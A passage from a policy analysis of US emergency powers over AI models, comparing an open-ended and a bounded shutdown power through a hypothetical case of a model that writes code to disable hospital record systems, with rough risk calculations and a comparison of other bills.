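Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, start from the opposite concern and want Washington to treat the security of AI laboratories as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The best argument for their view is the risk of theft. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its models has reason to count its own losses, but a stolen model could also harm people who aren't its customers. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights, though he offers no proof. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models.

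These positions are compatible if the law separates the two tasks. Security agencies could set standards against theft and inspect for compliance at all times, not only in emergencies, while a civilian body decided whether a model was safe enough to stay on sale. Cato's concern about how often officials used the emergency power would remain. In a poll Cato cites, 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, so politicians may face pressure to declare an emergency before there is one.

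### A model that helps attack hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a company has just released a new model, and a researcher reports that it will write working code to disable hospital record systems. The invented timetable below compares two emergency powers. The open-ended power lets a secretary order anything without giving reasons. The bounded power follows the FRONTIER Act in most respects but adds an examiner who already works inside the company.

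| Time | Open-ended power | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The researcher warns the government | The researcher warns the government and the examiner |
| Hour 2 | The secretary orders the whole model offline | The examiner is repeating the test |
| Hour 3 | The model is off for everyone, including hospitals that use it to summarise patient notes | The model is still on |
| Hour 5 | Officials begin checking the report | The examiner confirms that the code works and is not available elsewhere |
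| Hour 6 | The company asks what it has to fix | The secretary gives the company two hours to block the code |
| Hour 8 | The company is still waiting for an answer | The fix fails, and the secretary orders the model's hacking functions off, with written reasons |
| Hour 9 | No change | Those functions are off and the rest still works |
| Day 3 | Congress has seen nothing | Congress has the order and the reasons |
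| Day 45 | The order continues | The order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final one |

The bounds leave the dangerous functions available for six more hours. Suppose criminals using the model would disable a hospital once every ten days on average, at random times. The chance of at least one such attack in those six hours is

1 − e^(−6/240) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percent. If they would succeed once a day, it rises to 22 percent, which is a lot to risk for a more careful procedure.

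For a danger as urgent as that, the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary skip the technical assessment and the company's chance to fix the problem if the order includes a written explanation. The model could then be shut down by about hour 4, only an hour later than under the open-ended power. Most of the limits apply after the shutdown, when officials have to defend the order or let it end. The verifier could delay a shutdown longer than any of these limits. If the secretary heard of the danger only through a verifier that used its full 72 hours, the chance of an attack in that time would be about 95 percent at the once-a-day rate.

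If the researcher was wrong, the examiner finds at hour 5 of the six that the code does not work, and nobody loses access. Under the open-ended power, hospitals would already have lost a tool they were using, and the secretary would have no deadline for restoring it.

The other bills are poorly suited to this case. The Kill Switch Act would not allow an order yet, because there has only been a warning. Under Kennedy's bill, the company could act faster than any official, but nobody could force it to act.

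Limits on an emergency power also fail if officials can use a different power instead. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary who said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from copying the model might still be able to use export law, and a governor could try a state emergency law written for floods.
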